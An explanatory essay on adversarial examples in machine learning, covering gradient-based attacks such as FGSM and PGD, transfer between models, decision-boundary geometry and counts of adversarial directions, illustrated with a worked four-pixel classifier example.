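# Adversarial examples in feature space: single directions, many features at once, and transfer between models

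## What is an adversarial example, and what counts as a feature?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a machine learning model gets it wrong, although a person would still give it the original label. Most of the research concerns images. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reprints the best-known case, in which GoogLeNet, an image classifier from 2014, labels a photograph "panda" but labels it "gibbon" with high confidence after a pattern too faint to see is added. The pattern comes from a one-step attack called the fast gradient sign method. Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported the effect in deep neural networks in 2013 and found that other networks often misclassified an example made with one network, even if they had been trained on different images.

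### A four-pixel image

The vocabulary is easier to follow with an image small enough to work through by hand. This one has four pixels in a square, each with a brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white). A classifier, a model that gives each input one label from a fixed list, labels the image "left" or "right" according to which column is brighter.

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
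|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original brightness | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Weight in the "left" score | 3 | 2 | −2 | −3 |
| Perturbation | −0.1 | −0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Brightness afterwards | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

The classifier computes a score, called a logit, for each label and predicts the label with the highest logit. The logit for "left" is the weighted sum 3×0.7 + 2×0.4 − 2×0.6 − 3×0.3 = 0.8. The logit for "right" uses the same weights with their signs reversed, so it is −0.8, and the classifier predicts "left". This is correct because the left column adds up to 1.3 and the right column to 0.7.

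The margin is the correct label's logit minus the highest logit among the other labels, here 1.6. It is zero on the decision boundary, the surface in input space where the prediction changes. The gradient of the margin, here (6, 4, −4, −6), gives the rate at which the margin rises as each pixel brightens. This gradient is the same at every input because the classifier is linear. In a neural network it varies, so attackers compute it at each input with backpropagation, the algorithm also used to train the network.

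Now darken the top row by 0.1 and brighten the bottom row by 0.1. The margin falls by 2.0, to −0.4, and the classifier predicts "right". Yet the left column still adds up to 1.3 and the right column to 0.7. (The perturbation has in fact turned the picture upside down, which has no bearing on which column is brighter.)

The size of that change depends on the norm, the rule for measuring a vector's size. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, here 0.1. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, here √(4 × 0.1²) = 0.2. The perturbation budget ε is the largest size the attacker may use, so it has to be stated with a norm. This perturbation fits an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 but is twice the size allowed by an ℓ2 budget of 0.1. The distance to the decision boundary also depends on the norm. It is 0.08 in ℓ∞ (the margin divided by the sum of the gradient's absolute values) and about 0.157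 in ℓ2 (the margin divided by the gradient's length). Real networks have curved boundaries, so the DeepFool algorithm, which Wiyatno and colleagues describe, approximates the boundary by flat surfaces, steps to the nearest one, and repeats until the prediction changes.

### The definition, and how an attack searches

A classifier gives input x the label f(x), and a perturbation δ changes the input to x′ = x + δ. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definition, which requires the perturbation to stay within a budget, ‖δ‖ ≤ ε in the chosen norm. An untargeted attack succeeds if f(x′) ≠ f(x), while a targeted attack succeeds only if f(x′) is a label the attacker chose beforehand. The two are equivalent when there are only two labels, but they can differ greatly when there are a thousand. Wiyatno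 and colleagues point out that an untargeted attack can succeed by changing the label from Siberian husky to Alaskan malamute, while a targeted attack may have to change it from a dog to an airplane.

The true class must also stay the same, a condition the formula leaves out. Stevinson and colleagues checked this in a synthetic task, where the true class was the block of input numbers with the largest sum, by recomputing the sums after every attack. For photographs they assumed, as nearly everyone does, that the original label still holds. In the four-pixel case this assumption is safe for any ℓ∞ budget below 0.15, the smallest change that could make the columns equally bright.

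Most attacks in this literature use projected gradient descent (PGD). *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) framed the attack as an optimisation problem of finding the allowed perturbation that maximises the loss. The loss is the quantity that training reduces, and it grows as the model scores the correct label lower relative to the others. PGD searches for this perturbation in repeated steps.

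1. Follow the gradient. Compute how the loss changes with each input coordinate. For the four pixels, the loss rises when the top row darkens and the bottom row brightens.
2. Step. Under an ℓ∞ budget, move every pixel by the same small amount α in the direction that raises the loss. With α = 0.06, one step cuts the margin from 1.6 to 0.4, and the prediction survives.
3. Project back into the budget. A second step would bring the change to 0.12 per pixel, so with ε = 0.1 the attack trims it to 0.1, where the margin is −0.4 and the prediction is wrong. Under an ℓ2 budget the attack shortens the whole vector to length ε instead.

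Each step is x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π(x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇L)), where L is the loss, ∇L is its gradient with respect to the input, and Π is the projection. A targeted attack repeats the same step but subtracts the gradient term instead of adding it, to lower the loss for the attacker's chosen label.

On a real network, the search can end at different points depending on where it starts, so attackers restart it. Stevinson and colleagues used 50 steps of size ε/4 from five starting points. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, but granted that isolated perturbations with much higher loss might exist where PGD does not find them. A failed attack is therefore weaker evidence of robustness than a successful attack is of vulnerability.

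### Three things that researchers call a feature

Papers on adversarial examples use the word "feature" for three different objects, often without warning.

In its oldest use, "feature" means a coordinate of the input, such as a pixel. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) use the word this way in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* when they discuss the precision of features. They argue that because an 8-bit image discards everything finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, a classifier should ignore smaller changes. In this sense, the small image has four features.

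*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature as any function f that maps an input to a number. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label on average, E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0. It is robustly useful if the correlation stays positive even when an adversary picks the worst allowed perturbation δ for each input, E[min over δ of y·f(x+δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust.

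The four-pixel classifier has one of each. Let C be the left column minus the right column (0.6 in the example) and R the top row minus the bottom row (0.2). The margin is C + 5R. Nothing in the task justifies the 5R term, but suppose that in the training images the left-bright pictures were also slightly brighter at the top, and the right-bright ones slightly brighter at the bottom. Then R predicts the label on ordinary data, and training will use it. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 can lower either quantity by 0.4, which would leave C positive at 0.2 but make R negative at −0.2. The perturbation in the table lowers only R. If the other images resemble this one, C is robust and R is non-robust.

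Ilyas and colleagues argue that much adversarial vulnerability comes from non-robust features, which models learn because standard training rewards any correlation with the label, robust or not. They do not claim that this explains all adversarial vulnerability. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, from January 2026, uses the term "adversarial bugs" for examples that do not directly use non-robust features and come from blind spots in one particular set of weights.

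Interpretability researchers, who study what networks compute internally, use "feature" in a third way. A layer of a network turns each input into a list of numbers, its activation vector h. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, treat features as properties of the input that the network represents by directions in the space of these vectors. The general form of the claim is the linear representation hypothesis:

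h ≈ Σ aⱼ vⱼ

Here vⱼ is the direction for feature j, and aⱼ is how strongly the input activates it. The features can be complicated non-linear functions of the input, but the map from features to activations has to be linear. If the four-pixel classifier had a hidden layer of two units holding C and R, the original image would give h = 0.6·(1, 0) + 0.2·(0, 1). The perturbation would move h along the second direction only, to (0.6, −0.2).

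The function sense and the direction sense overlap but are not interchangeable. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) counts each unit of a network's representation layer as a feature in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues, so a feature there is both a function of the input and an axis of activation space. Elhage and colleagues considered defining features as arbitrary functions but decided against it because "cat" and "car" look like features, whereas "cat plus car" looks like a mixture of two. Under the 2019 definition from Ilyas and colleagues, the mixture also counts as a feature.

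The hypothesis is also only partly true. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version, in which networks represent all their features as directions, from a weak one, in which they represent some that way. The strong version has counterexamples. Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and one type of recurrent network stores a token's position in concentric shells. The weak version has plenty of support but is hard to refute, since nobody can test every feature in every model. Even a single result can depend on how the researcher words the feature. Linear readouts of a model trained on records of the board game Othello reached 62–75% accuracy when the feature was "black or white" and 99% when it was "mine or yours".

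Stevinson and colleagues assume the hypothesis and work mostly at the last layer of a classifier, where it is easiest to justify. There the logit for class c is a dot product, z_c = w_c · h, so the weight vector w_c gives the direction for that class. The difference w_k − w_j is perpendicular to the decision boundary between classes j and k. In earlier layers, researchers must first find the directions using methods that can introduce errors, so claims about attacks on "features" there deserve more caution. The directions also don't have to be at right angles, because a layer can hold more features than it has dimensions, an arrangement known as superposition.

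### One demand on the output, or several

A perturbation δ fools the four-pixel classifier if it lowers the margin by more than 1.6. The change in the margin is the dot product of the gradient with δ, so a step along a single vector can be enough. Many other steps also work, as long as their component along that vector is large enough.

Suppose the model has a second output, which predicts whether the photograph is from daytime or nighttime. It depends only on total brightness and predicts "day" when the four pixels add up to more than 1.8. The photograph is from daytime and its pixels add up to 2.0, so the prediction is correct. Darkening every pixel by slightly more than 0.05 brings the total below 1.8 and makes the prediction wrong.

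A perturbation within an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 can therefore easily cause either error, but none within that budget can cause both. Darkening the top row helps cause both errors, but the bottom row has to brighten for one and darken for the other. The smallest perturbation that causes both darkens three pixels, brightens the bottom right one, and needs a budget of just over 0.12.

How much larger a perturbation must be to cause a second error as well as the first depends on the angle between the gradients. If both gradients point the same way, the step that causes the first error might also cause the second, but if they point in exactly opposite directions, no step size would cause both. Goodfellow and colleagues noted in 2014 that even in a linear classifier with many classes, one perturbation usually cannot align with every class's weight vector. Still, one small perturbation can cause errors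 on many images. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) reported single perturbations that fooled the deep image classifiers of the time on most natural images.

### What transfer means, and how to count it

So far, we have assumed that the attacker can compute gradients on the model under attack, called the target model. Often the attacker has no access to the target and instead makes the perturbation on another model, the source model, hoping it also fools the target. The perturbation transfers if it does, and the transfer rate is the share of perturbations that transfer.

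A transfer rate depends on which images are counted. Suppose that out of 1,000 test images, the source model labels 950 correctly, the target model labels 930 correctly, and both get the same 900 right. A careful count includes only those 900. Without that filter, an attack that changed nothing would score 7%, the target's ordinary error rate. Images that the source model already gets wrong are excluded too, because the attack has no correct prediction to overturn and, as Wiyatno and colleagues observe, a push across the nearest boundary might even correct the mistake. If the attack then fools the source model on 800 of the 900 images, and 400 of those 800 perturbed images also fool the target, the transfer rate is 50% of successful attacks, or 44% of all attempts. Both figures are legitimate, but they are not comparable with each other. Targeted transfer is a stricter test because the target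 model must also produce the chosen label.

Some papers report the target's accuracy under attack instead of a transfer rate. Mądry and colleagues trained a network to resist attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. It was 46% accurate under direct attacks and 64% accurate under transferred ones, so the transferred attacks were weaker. The 36% error rate under transferred attacks is not a transfer rate, because it includes images that the network would have misclassified anyway.

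Transfer also depends on which network the perturbations were made on. Goodfellow and colleagues compared an ordinary network for handwritten digits with one they had trained on adversarial examples. Perturbations made on the ordinary network produced a 19.6% error rate on the adversarially trained one, while perturbations made on the adversarially trained network produced a 40.9% error rate on the ordinary one. Both networks misclassified only about 1% of clean digits, so excluding the digits they already got wrong would hardly change the gap.

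## Why can a small step in one direction change a prediction?

The four-pixel classifier made its mistake because changing each of the four pixels by 0.1 lowered the margin, by 2.0 in total. An ordinary photograph has thousands of pixels, so the sum of these effects has thousands of terms. In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues based their linear explanation of adversarial examples on this sum. They argued that deep networks were too linear, whereas researchers had usually suspected that they were too non-linear.

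### The worst step for a linear score

If a model's score is a weighted sum of its inputs, w·x, a perturbation η changes it by w·η = w₁η₁ + … + wₙηₙ. An ℓ∞ limit of ε lets each ηᵢ vary independently between −ε and ε, so the attacker can maximise each term separately. The term wᵢηᵢ reaches its maximum, ε|wᵢ|, when ηᵢ is ε for a positive weight and −ε for a negative one. The perturbation that raises the score most is therefore η = ε·sign(w), which raises it by ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|), written ε‖w‖₁. If the average absolute weight is m, the increase is εmn, which grows with the number of inputs n even though no input changes by more than ε.

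Suppose an invented classifier takes CIFAR-10 images, which have 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 inputs. Every weight is 0.01 or −0.01, and ε is 8/255, a common limit for these images. The worst step changes the score by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96. If a coin toss instead decides the sign of each 8/255 change, most of the terms cancel, and the typical change in the score (the standard deviation) is √3072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.017. Both perturbations have the same size in every pixel, but the worst step's effect is √3072 ≈ 55 times as large.

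A network's loss J is not a weighted sum of its inputs, but over a short enough step it behaves like one:

J(x + η) ≈ J(x) + η·∇J(x)

The gradient now replaces the weights, so the best step is η = ε·sign(∇J(x)). This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), and it needs only one gradient computation. (Under an ℓ2 budget, the best step points along the gradient itself.) The method is exact for a linear classifier, and the perturbation of the four-pixel image was an FGSM step. Goodfellow and colleagues also applied FGSM to a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate. With ε = 0.25, the error rate rose to 99%.

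### From a linear score to a deep network

Goodfellow and colleagues expected the argument to apply to neural networks too, because engineers build them from nearly linear parts. The rectified linear unit (ReLU), for example, outputs zero for a negative input and leaves a positive one unchanged. Such parts make training easier, and they should also make a network respond to a small step much as a linear model would. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, FGSM with ε = 0.25 gave a maxout network (another piecewise linear design) an error rate of 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6%. This ε is large, a quarter of the brightness range, though people can still read the digits.

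"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also tested networks made of radial basis functions, which respond strongly only to inputs close to a stored point. These networks were still vulnerable, misclassifying 55.4% of adversarial examples, but their average confidence on the mistakes was just 1.2%. The low confidence fits the idea that linear behaviour produces confident errors far from the data.

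A separate control tested whether the direction of the perturbation mattered or only its size. Networks trained on images with random noise of ±ε in every pixel still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples, whereas a network trained on FGSM examples misclassified 17.9%. This fits the coin-toss calculation, in which random noise hardly ever moves the score far in the harmful direction. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved a digit further and further along its FGSM direction, the logits changed in nearly straight segments and the wrong predictions persisted over a wide range of ε. So the errors weren't in the tiny, scattered pockets of input space that Szegedy and colleagues had suggested.

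The success of the DeepFool attack, which repeatedly approximates the boundary as flat, is further, indirect evidence. According to *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), the experiments in *DeepFool* (2015) found almost all test images very close to a boundary in common image classifiers of the time. A flat approximation is evidently a good enough guide to reach the boundary, but this doesn't show how much the boundary bends.

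*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linearity assumption more strictly. A ReLU network is exactly linear within each of a huge number of regions, and its gradient changes at the borders between them. The paper found that the path from an image to its FGSM version crosses many regions, which are more densely packed than along random directions. It treats this as a refutation of the linear explanation. The result does refute exact linearity, but I would not expect a count of borders to settle whether the network is approximately linear, because the output can stay almost linear along a path that crosses a hundred borders if the gradient barely changes at each.

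In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured the curvature of decision boundaries in residual networks (a standard image architecture) trained on CIFAR-10. At every boundary point they examined, the boundary curved towards the image in some directions and away from it in others. The curvature was more extreme in the directions that attacks use than in random ones, so the flat approximation is less accurate in the directions where attackers rely on it.

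They also found that adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples during training, moved the boundary further from the images and made it flatter, so the more robust networks had more linear boundaries. This result is harder to reconcile with the phrase "too linear", but it is consistent with the linear account. Even a perfectly linear model can be robust or fragile, depending on how large its margin is relative to its gradient. Linearity only determines how well one gradient predicts the effect of a whole step.

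Some recent work still conflates steepness with linearity. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026), a study of images altered so that models learn little useful from them, uses the drop in accuracy under FGSM as a proxy for how linear a network is. A steep gradient would produce the same drop even if the network weren't close to linear, so the proxy assumes the linear explanation and can't be used to test it.

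### One direction for most images

If the direction matters more than the starting point, a perturbation made for one image might work on others. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues looked for a single vector v that changes the prediction on most images. Their algorithm starts with v = 0 and goes through a set of training images. For each image whose label v doesn't yet change, it uses DeepFool to find the smallest addition to v that takes the image across a decision boundary, adds this to v, and trims v to keep it within a size limit. It repeats this process until v changes the labels of a large enough share of the set.

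"Universal adversarial perturbations" used 10,000 ImageNet photographs, about ten from each of 1,000 classes, to compute a single perturbation for each network, then added it to 50,000 other images. With an ℓ∞ budget of 10, on a scale where pixel values go up to about 250, the perturbations changed the predicted label on between 77.8% and 93.7% of the test images across six networks. At an ℓ2 length of 2,000, about 4% of the length of an average image, the universal perturbation changed the label predicted by CaffeNet, one of the six, on 85% of images, compared with 10% for a random vector of the same length.

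Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues proposed that a universal perturbation, a single change that fools a network on most images, exists because the decision boundaries near different images face similar ways. The shortest perturbation that fools the network on an image is perpendicular to the boundary it crosses, so its direction shows which way that boundary faces. They collected these perturbations for many images and found that a small number of directions accounted for most of them. A random vector built from the 100 leading directions fooled CaffeNet on nearly 38% of new images. They estimated that if the boundaries were uncorrelated, a universal perturbation would need a length of roughly 20,000 instead of 2,000, about the same as random noise that fools the network on most images.

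Training on universal perturbations helped only a little. On VGG-F, the network tested, it cut the fooling rate of a newly computed perturbation from 93.7% to 76.2%, and after a second round the rate was 80.0%.

These rates are high partly because any change of label counts, and different images can end up with different wrong labels. In practice, most images ended up in a few "dominant" classes. In a linear classifier with 1,000 equally common classes, a v that raises one class's logit far enough above all the others fools the classifier on every image outside that class, which is 99.9% of them. This doesn't work with only two classes, because a fixed v shifts every margin the same way and so moves images of one class further from the boundary. A fooling rate of 90% is therefore good evidence that many boundaries are oriented similarly, but it is little evidence about whether one vector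 could produce many errors of the attacker's choosing.

### Which directions are sensitive?

Given a gradient, the linear account predicts which small step changes the score most and roughly by how much, and it explains why noise of the same size changes the score so much less. It doesn't explain why training produces a gradient that is so large compared with the margin, or why the gradient points in the direction it does.

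*A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) examines the argument from high dimension. It agrees that w·η grows with the number of pixels, but points out that w·x does too if the weights and pixel values keep the same distributions. Tanay and Griffin tested this by enlarging the MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, about fifty times as many, and training a linear classifier at each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Fooling them on 99% of the digits took an ℓ2 perturbation of 4.6 at the small size and 31 at the large one, or about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, so the extra pixels made no real difference.

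However, enlarging a digit adds pixels without adding detail, so this is a fairly weak test. The number of inputs matters when the image's own contributions to the score mostly cancel while the attacker's changes all push the score in the same direction. Whether the image's contributions cancel depends on the data and the weights, not just the number of pixels.

Tanay and Griffin also built a linear classifier with no adversarial examples. They trained it on 100 × 100 images whose left half was random noise and whose right half was all black in one class and all white in the other. The trained classifier gave pixels in the left half weights near zero and pixels in the right half equal weights. To reach the boundary, an attacker has to turn the whole right half grey, and by then a person can't tell the class either. Linear behaviour in 10,000 dimensions is therefore not enough to cause adversarial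 examples, contrary to what Goodfellow and colleagues had claimed.

Tanay and Griffin argue that a linear classifier's vulnerability depends on how far its boundary tilts. They measure the tilt as the angle between its weight vector and that of the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns each image to the class whose average image is closer. If the data hardly vary along some direction, the boundary can tilt a long way along it with almost no effect on accuracy. In their example, the variance along one direction is a millionth of the variance across it, and increasing the tilt from 9° to 81° changes the predicted label of only 0.2% of the images. If the boundary starts out tilted in that direction alone and passes midway between the class averages, its distance from each average falls to about a sixth of what it was (cos 81° ÷ cos 9°).

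The four-pixel classifier has the same fault. Its margin is C + 5R, where C compares the columns and R compares the rows. With C alone, the ℓ∞ distance to the boundary would be 0.15, but the 5R term reduces it to 0.08. If R varies little in ordinary images, testing on such images might never reveal the fault.

The tilt depended on regularisation, a training penalty on large weights. On the 3s and 7s, strong regularisation kept the angle to about 4°, while weak regularisation let it reach 83°. The weakly regularised classifiers were overfitting, and their perturbations were small and looked like noise. The weights avoided directions with no variance because those can't help fit the training labels. That leaves directions that vary a little and help fit the labels, and non-robust features would also match this description.

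Tanay and Griffin suspected that deep networks suffer from a non-linear version of this overfitting, but they tested only linear classifiers. Even with these, regularisation stopped helping once they rescaled the inputs so that low-variance directions counted as much as the others. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) extended the idea to deep networks by conjecturing that adversarial training removes the tilt.

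Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, proposed an explanation for why a small step can cross a deep network's decision boundary. Natural images lie on or near a surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the space of all possible pixel values, and training tests the boundary only there. They argue that the boundary first moves close to this surface nearly everywhere, then forms shallow dimples that leave each training image on the correct side. On this account, the shortest path across the boundary is straight off the surface, away from natural images.

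They could observe both phases in two and three dimensions. For a CIFAR-10 network, they could only track the average distance from test images to the boundary, which fell in the first few epochs and then fluctuated. The distance was already small before training began, so this drop is weak support for the first phase.

Their attack experiments are more informative. They approximated the surface with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and rebuilds them. They then ran three versions of PGD: one unrestricted, one confined to the surface, and one confined to directions perpendicular to it.

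| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of an ordinary perturbation ÷ length of its part along the surface | 3.68 | 5.59 | 5.5 |
| The same ratio expected for a random vector | 7 | 4.89 | 6.48 |
| Distance needed along the surface ÷ unrestricted distance | 3.64 | 6.23 | 5.70 |
| Distance needed off the surface ÷ unrestricted distance | 1.03 | 1.01 | 1.02 |

Attacks along the surface needed steps about four to six times as long and made visible changes, such as painting a plane to look like a bird. Keeping attacks off the surface added almost nothing to the step length. But only the CIFAR-10 perturbations were closer to perpendicular to the surface than a random vector would be, so most of the perpendicularity comes from the surface having so few dimensions.

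The distances also follow from the linear account. If the boundary is flat and the perturbation points along the gradient, the third row should equal the first, and it nearly does. Under the same geometry, the last row should be 1.04, 1.02 and 1.02. The measurements therefore support the claim that the boundary is close in directions off the surface, but a flat, tilted boundary would produce them just as well as a dimpled one. Shamir and colleagues also expected adversarial training to deepen the dimples and make the boundary turn more sharply, but Paiton and colleagues found it flatter at the points they measured. The boundary may turn sharply elsewhere, but nobody has shown that it does.

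Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, give a newer geometric account based on the regions between the boundaries. They started from random noise and adjusted it until a CIFAR-10 classifier assigned it to a chosen class with more than 90% confidence. The images they collected for each class spread over about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions, while real photographs of a class spread over about 10 by the same measure. They argue that a region that spans so many dimensions must pass close to every image. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions were more robust.

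That correlation is the best evidence for their view, but high dimension can't be enough on its own either. In Tanay and Griffin's black-and-white problem, each class takes up half of a 10,000-dimensional space, and still no small step leads from one class to the other.

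## How many different perturbations fool a model on one input?

On a flat boundary, a step of length ε at an angle to the gradient moves as far toward the boundary as a step of length ε × cos(angle) along the gradient, so an attacker whose budget exceeds the distance to the boundary can cross it without following the gradient exactly. For the four-pixel image, the ℓ2 distance is about 0.157, so under a budget of 0.2 any direction works if its cosine with the gradient is at least 0.157/0.2 ≈ 0.78. This threshold is the required cosine, α (unrelated to the α used for PGD's step size).

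The directions that fool the model form a cone around the gradient. In three dimensions, even a narrow cone contains three vectors that don't lie in one plane, so it spans the whole space, although hardly any random direction falls inside it. Every cone has full dimension in this sense, so a useful count needs a stricter condition. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) counted mutually perpendicular directions that fool the model. A three-dimensional cone contains three such directions only if its sides are at least 55° from its axis, which is the angle between a cube's diagonal and its edges.

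### At most 1/α² directions at right angles

Let g be the gradient and r₁, …, r_k be unit vectors at right angles to each other, each with a cosine of at least α with g. Tramèr and colleagues proved that k is at most 1/α², rounded down, and that a set of this size exists if the space has enough dimensions.

The upper limit follows from Pythagoras's theorem. The component of g along rᵢ is g·rᵢ, which is at least α‖g‖. The squares of components along perpendicular directions can't add up to more than the squared length of g, so

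kα²‖g‖² ≤ (g·r₁)² + … + (g·r_k)² ≤ ‖g‖²

and dividing by α²‖g‖² gives k ≤ 1/α².

Let k be the smaller of 1/α² rounded down and the number of dimensions d. If we rotate the coordinates so that g points along (1, …, 1, 0, …, 0), with k ones, the first k coordinate axes form a set that reaches the limit. They are at right angles to each other, and each has a cosine of 1/√k with g, which is at least α.

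In a network, α depends on how much the loss has to rise. Suppose the prediction becomes wrong once the loss has risen by γ. To first order, a perturbation of length ε raises the loss by ε‖g‖ times its cosine with g, so it succeeds if that cosine is at least

α = γ / (ε‖g‖)

The number of perpendicular directions is (ε‖g‖/γ)², rounded down, where ε is the budget. The paper prints this ratio upside down, which would mean that a smaller budget allowed more directions. Doubling the budget roughly quadruples the number, so a count of directions means little without its budget. On a flat boundary, the formula becomes (ε/d)², where d is the distance to the boundary. The four-pixel image is 0.157 from the boundary, so a budget of 0.2 allows only one direction, since (0.2/0.157)² ≈ 1.6, but a budget of 0.32 allows all four.

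A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs. If the budget is ten times the distance to the boundary, then α = 0.1 and 100 perpendicular directions succeed. The cosine between g and a random direction has mean zero and standard deviation 1/√3072 ≈ 0.018, so 0.1 is about 5.5 standard deviations above the mean. A Gaussian approximation, rather than a measurement, implies that only about 1.5 in 100 million random directions succeed. With 100 inputs instead of 3,072, the same α would still give 100 perpendicular directions, but about 16% of random ones would succeed. The number of perpendicular directions depends only on α, while the share of random directions that succeed falls sharply as dimensions are added for a fixed α.

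### Counts on trained networks

Tramèr and colleagues used the lemma's construction to search for perturbations on MNIST digits, with an ℓ2 budget of 5, or about 0.18 per pixel if spread evenly over all 784 pixels. They didn't know γ in advance, so they tried several values and kept the one that produced the most perturbations that fooled the network. They then tested those perturbations on a second network. They did this for two pairs of networks, one fully connected, meaning that each unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer, and one convolutional, the usual design for images.

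| Search method | Source network | Perpendicular directions that fooled the source (average) | Of these, directions that transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lemma's construction | Fully connected | 44.28 | 24.87 |
| Lemma's construction | Convolutional | 15.18 | 2.24 |
| Second-order approximation | Fully connected | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Convex optimisation | Fully connected | 2.58 | 0.45 |

For the most vulnerable digits, the construction found over 200 directions. A single gradient step transferred far more reliably than these directions did, at 94% for the fully connected pair and 69% for the convolutional pair. The linear account would predict this, because when the set is as large as the lemma allows, each direction only just crosses a flat boundary. A gradient step with the same budget goes well past that boundary, so it is more likely to cross a second network's boundary too.

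The two low counts in the table depend heavily on how each method searched. The second-order method started with the best perturbation it could find, which was almost exactly the gradient, and then looked for others at right angles to it. On a flat boundary there are none, because a step perpendicular to the gradient leaves the loss unchanged. The lemma's construction finds many by leaving the gradient out of the set and spreading the directions evenly around the gradient. The convex method searched only the region around each digit where the network is exactly linear, and that region evidently contains few adversarial examples.

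Tramèr and colleagues also sampled random points of length 5 in the space spanned by the working directions. For the fully connected pair, these points fooled the source model 99% of the time and the target 89%. For the convolutional pair, the rates were 80% and 63%. If the boundary were flat, rates this high would require combining the directions with only positive weights. With weights of either sign, half the points would lower the loss, and only about 16% would raise it enough to fool the model. So either the points came from a cone rather than the full subspace, or the boundary curves around the digit.

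A perturbation can push a pixel below black or above white. Tramèr and colleagues clipped such pixels back into range, which changes the perturbation's direction. When Paiton and colleagues repeated the procedure on 100 MNIST digits, no pair of clipped perturbations was exactly perpendicular, and they concluded that the published dimensions rest on ill-defined subspaces. Requiring exact right angles is a strict test, since two perturbations at 85° are still quite different. But I would read 44.28 as the number of distinct perturbations that worked, not as the dimension of a subspace.

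A malware classifier, like a digit classifier, can be fooled by many different perturbations of one input. Tramèr and colleagues ran a variant of the experiment on DREBIN, a set of Android apps. Their classifier used 1,000 yes-or-no features to separate malware from harmless apps. They divided the most influential features into non-overlapping groups of at most ten, so the perturbations from flipping different groups were perpendicular. At least one group fooled the classifier for 89% of apps. On average, 42 groups fooled it, and 22 of those also fooled a second classifier. Flipping ten random features did not reduce the classifier's accuracy. The researchers didn't check whether the altered malware still worked.

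For ImageNet photographs, *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) searched for up to 100 perpendicular directions that fool the model at each of 500 points, under an ℓ∞ budget. On Inception v3, a standard classifier of the time, it found more than 50 for 30% of the points. On an adversarially trained version, at the larger budgets, the search found no such direction aligned with the gradient for about 80% of points, but at least 90 for most of the others. The paper attributes the failed searches to gradient masking, in which a defence hides useful gradients without moving the decision boundary far. A count that relies on the gradient can't distinguish gradient masking from real robustness.

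### Attacks confined to a subspace

Sometimes an attacker controls only part of the input, such as one sensor out of several. The lemma gives a rough estimate of how many dimensions are enough. A random subspace V with m of the d dimensions contains a direction whose cosine with the gradient is about √(m/d). For the CIFAR-10 image with α = 0.1, that cosine reaches the required value at m ≈ 31. A random 31-dimensional subspace therefore contains a working perturbation about half the time, and a 62-dimensional one almost always does, even though a single random direction almost never works.

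Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, tested how the success of such attacks depends on the size of the subspace. They found that under an ℓp budget ε, the success rate depends on just one quantity:

ε × (dim V / dim X)^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1

Here X is the whole input space. An attacker restricted to a tenth of the dimensions needs ten times the budget under the ℓ∞ norm (q = 1), but only √10 ≈ 3.2 times the budget under the ℓ2 norm (q = 2). These results are consistent because changing a tenth of the pixels by ten times as much each multiplies the Euclidean length of the perturbation by √10.

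The formula comes from a linear classifier with the score w·x + b. Suppose the attacker may change only a random set S of m coordinates of x, out of n.

1. Within an ℓp budget of ε, the largest possible change in the score is ε(Σ|wᵢ|^q)^(1/q), with the sum running over S. For p = ∞ this is the sign step of Goodfellow and colleagues, restricted to S.
2. A random S contains, on average, a share m/n of the full sum of |wᵢ|^q over all n inputs.
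3. Taking the q-th root, the attacker can change the score by about (m/n)^(1/q) times as much as with access to every input. (For q > 1 this treats the root of an average as the average of the roots, a small error if m is large.)
4. The attack succeeds if this change is at least |w·x + b|, the size of the score. The budget and the dimension affect the outcome only through the product ε(m/n)^(1/q).

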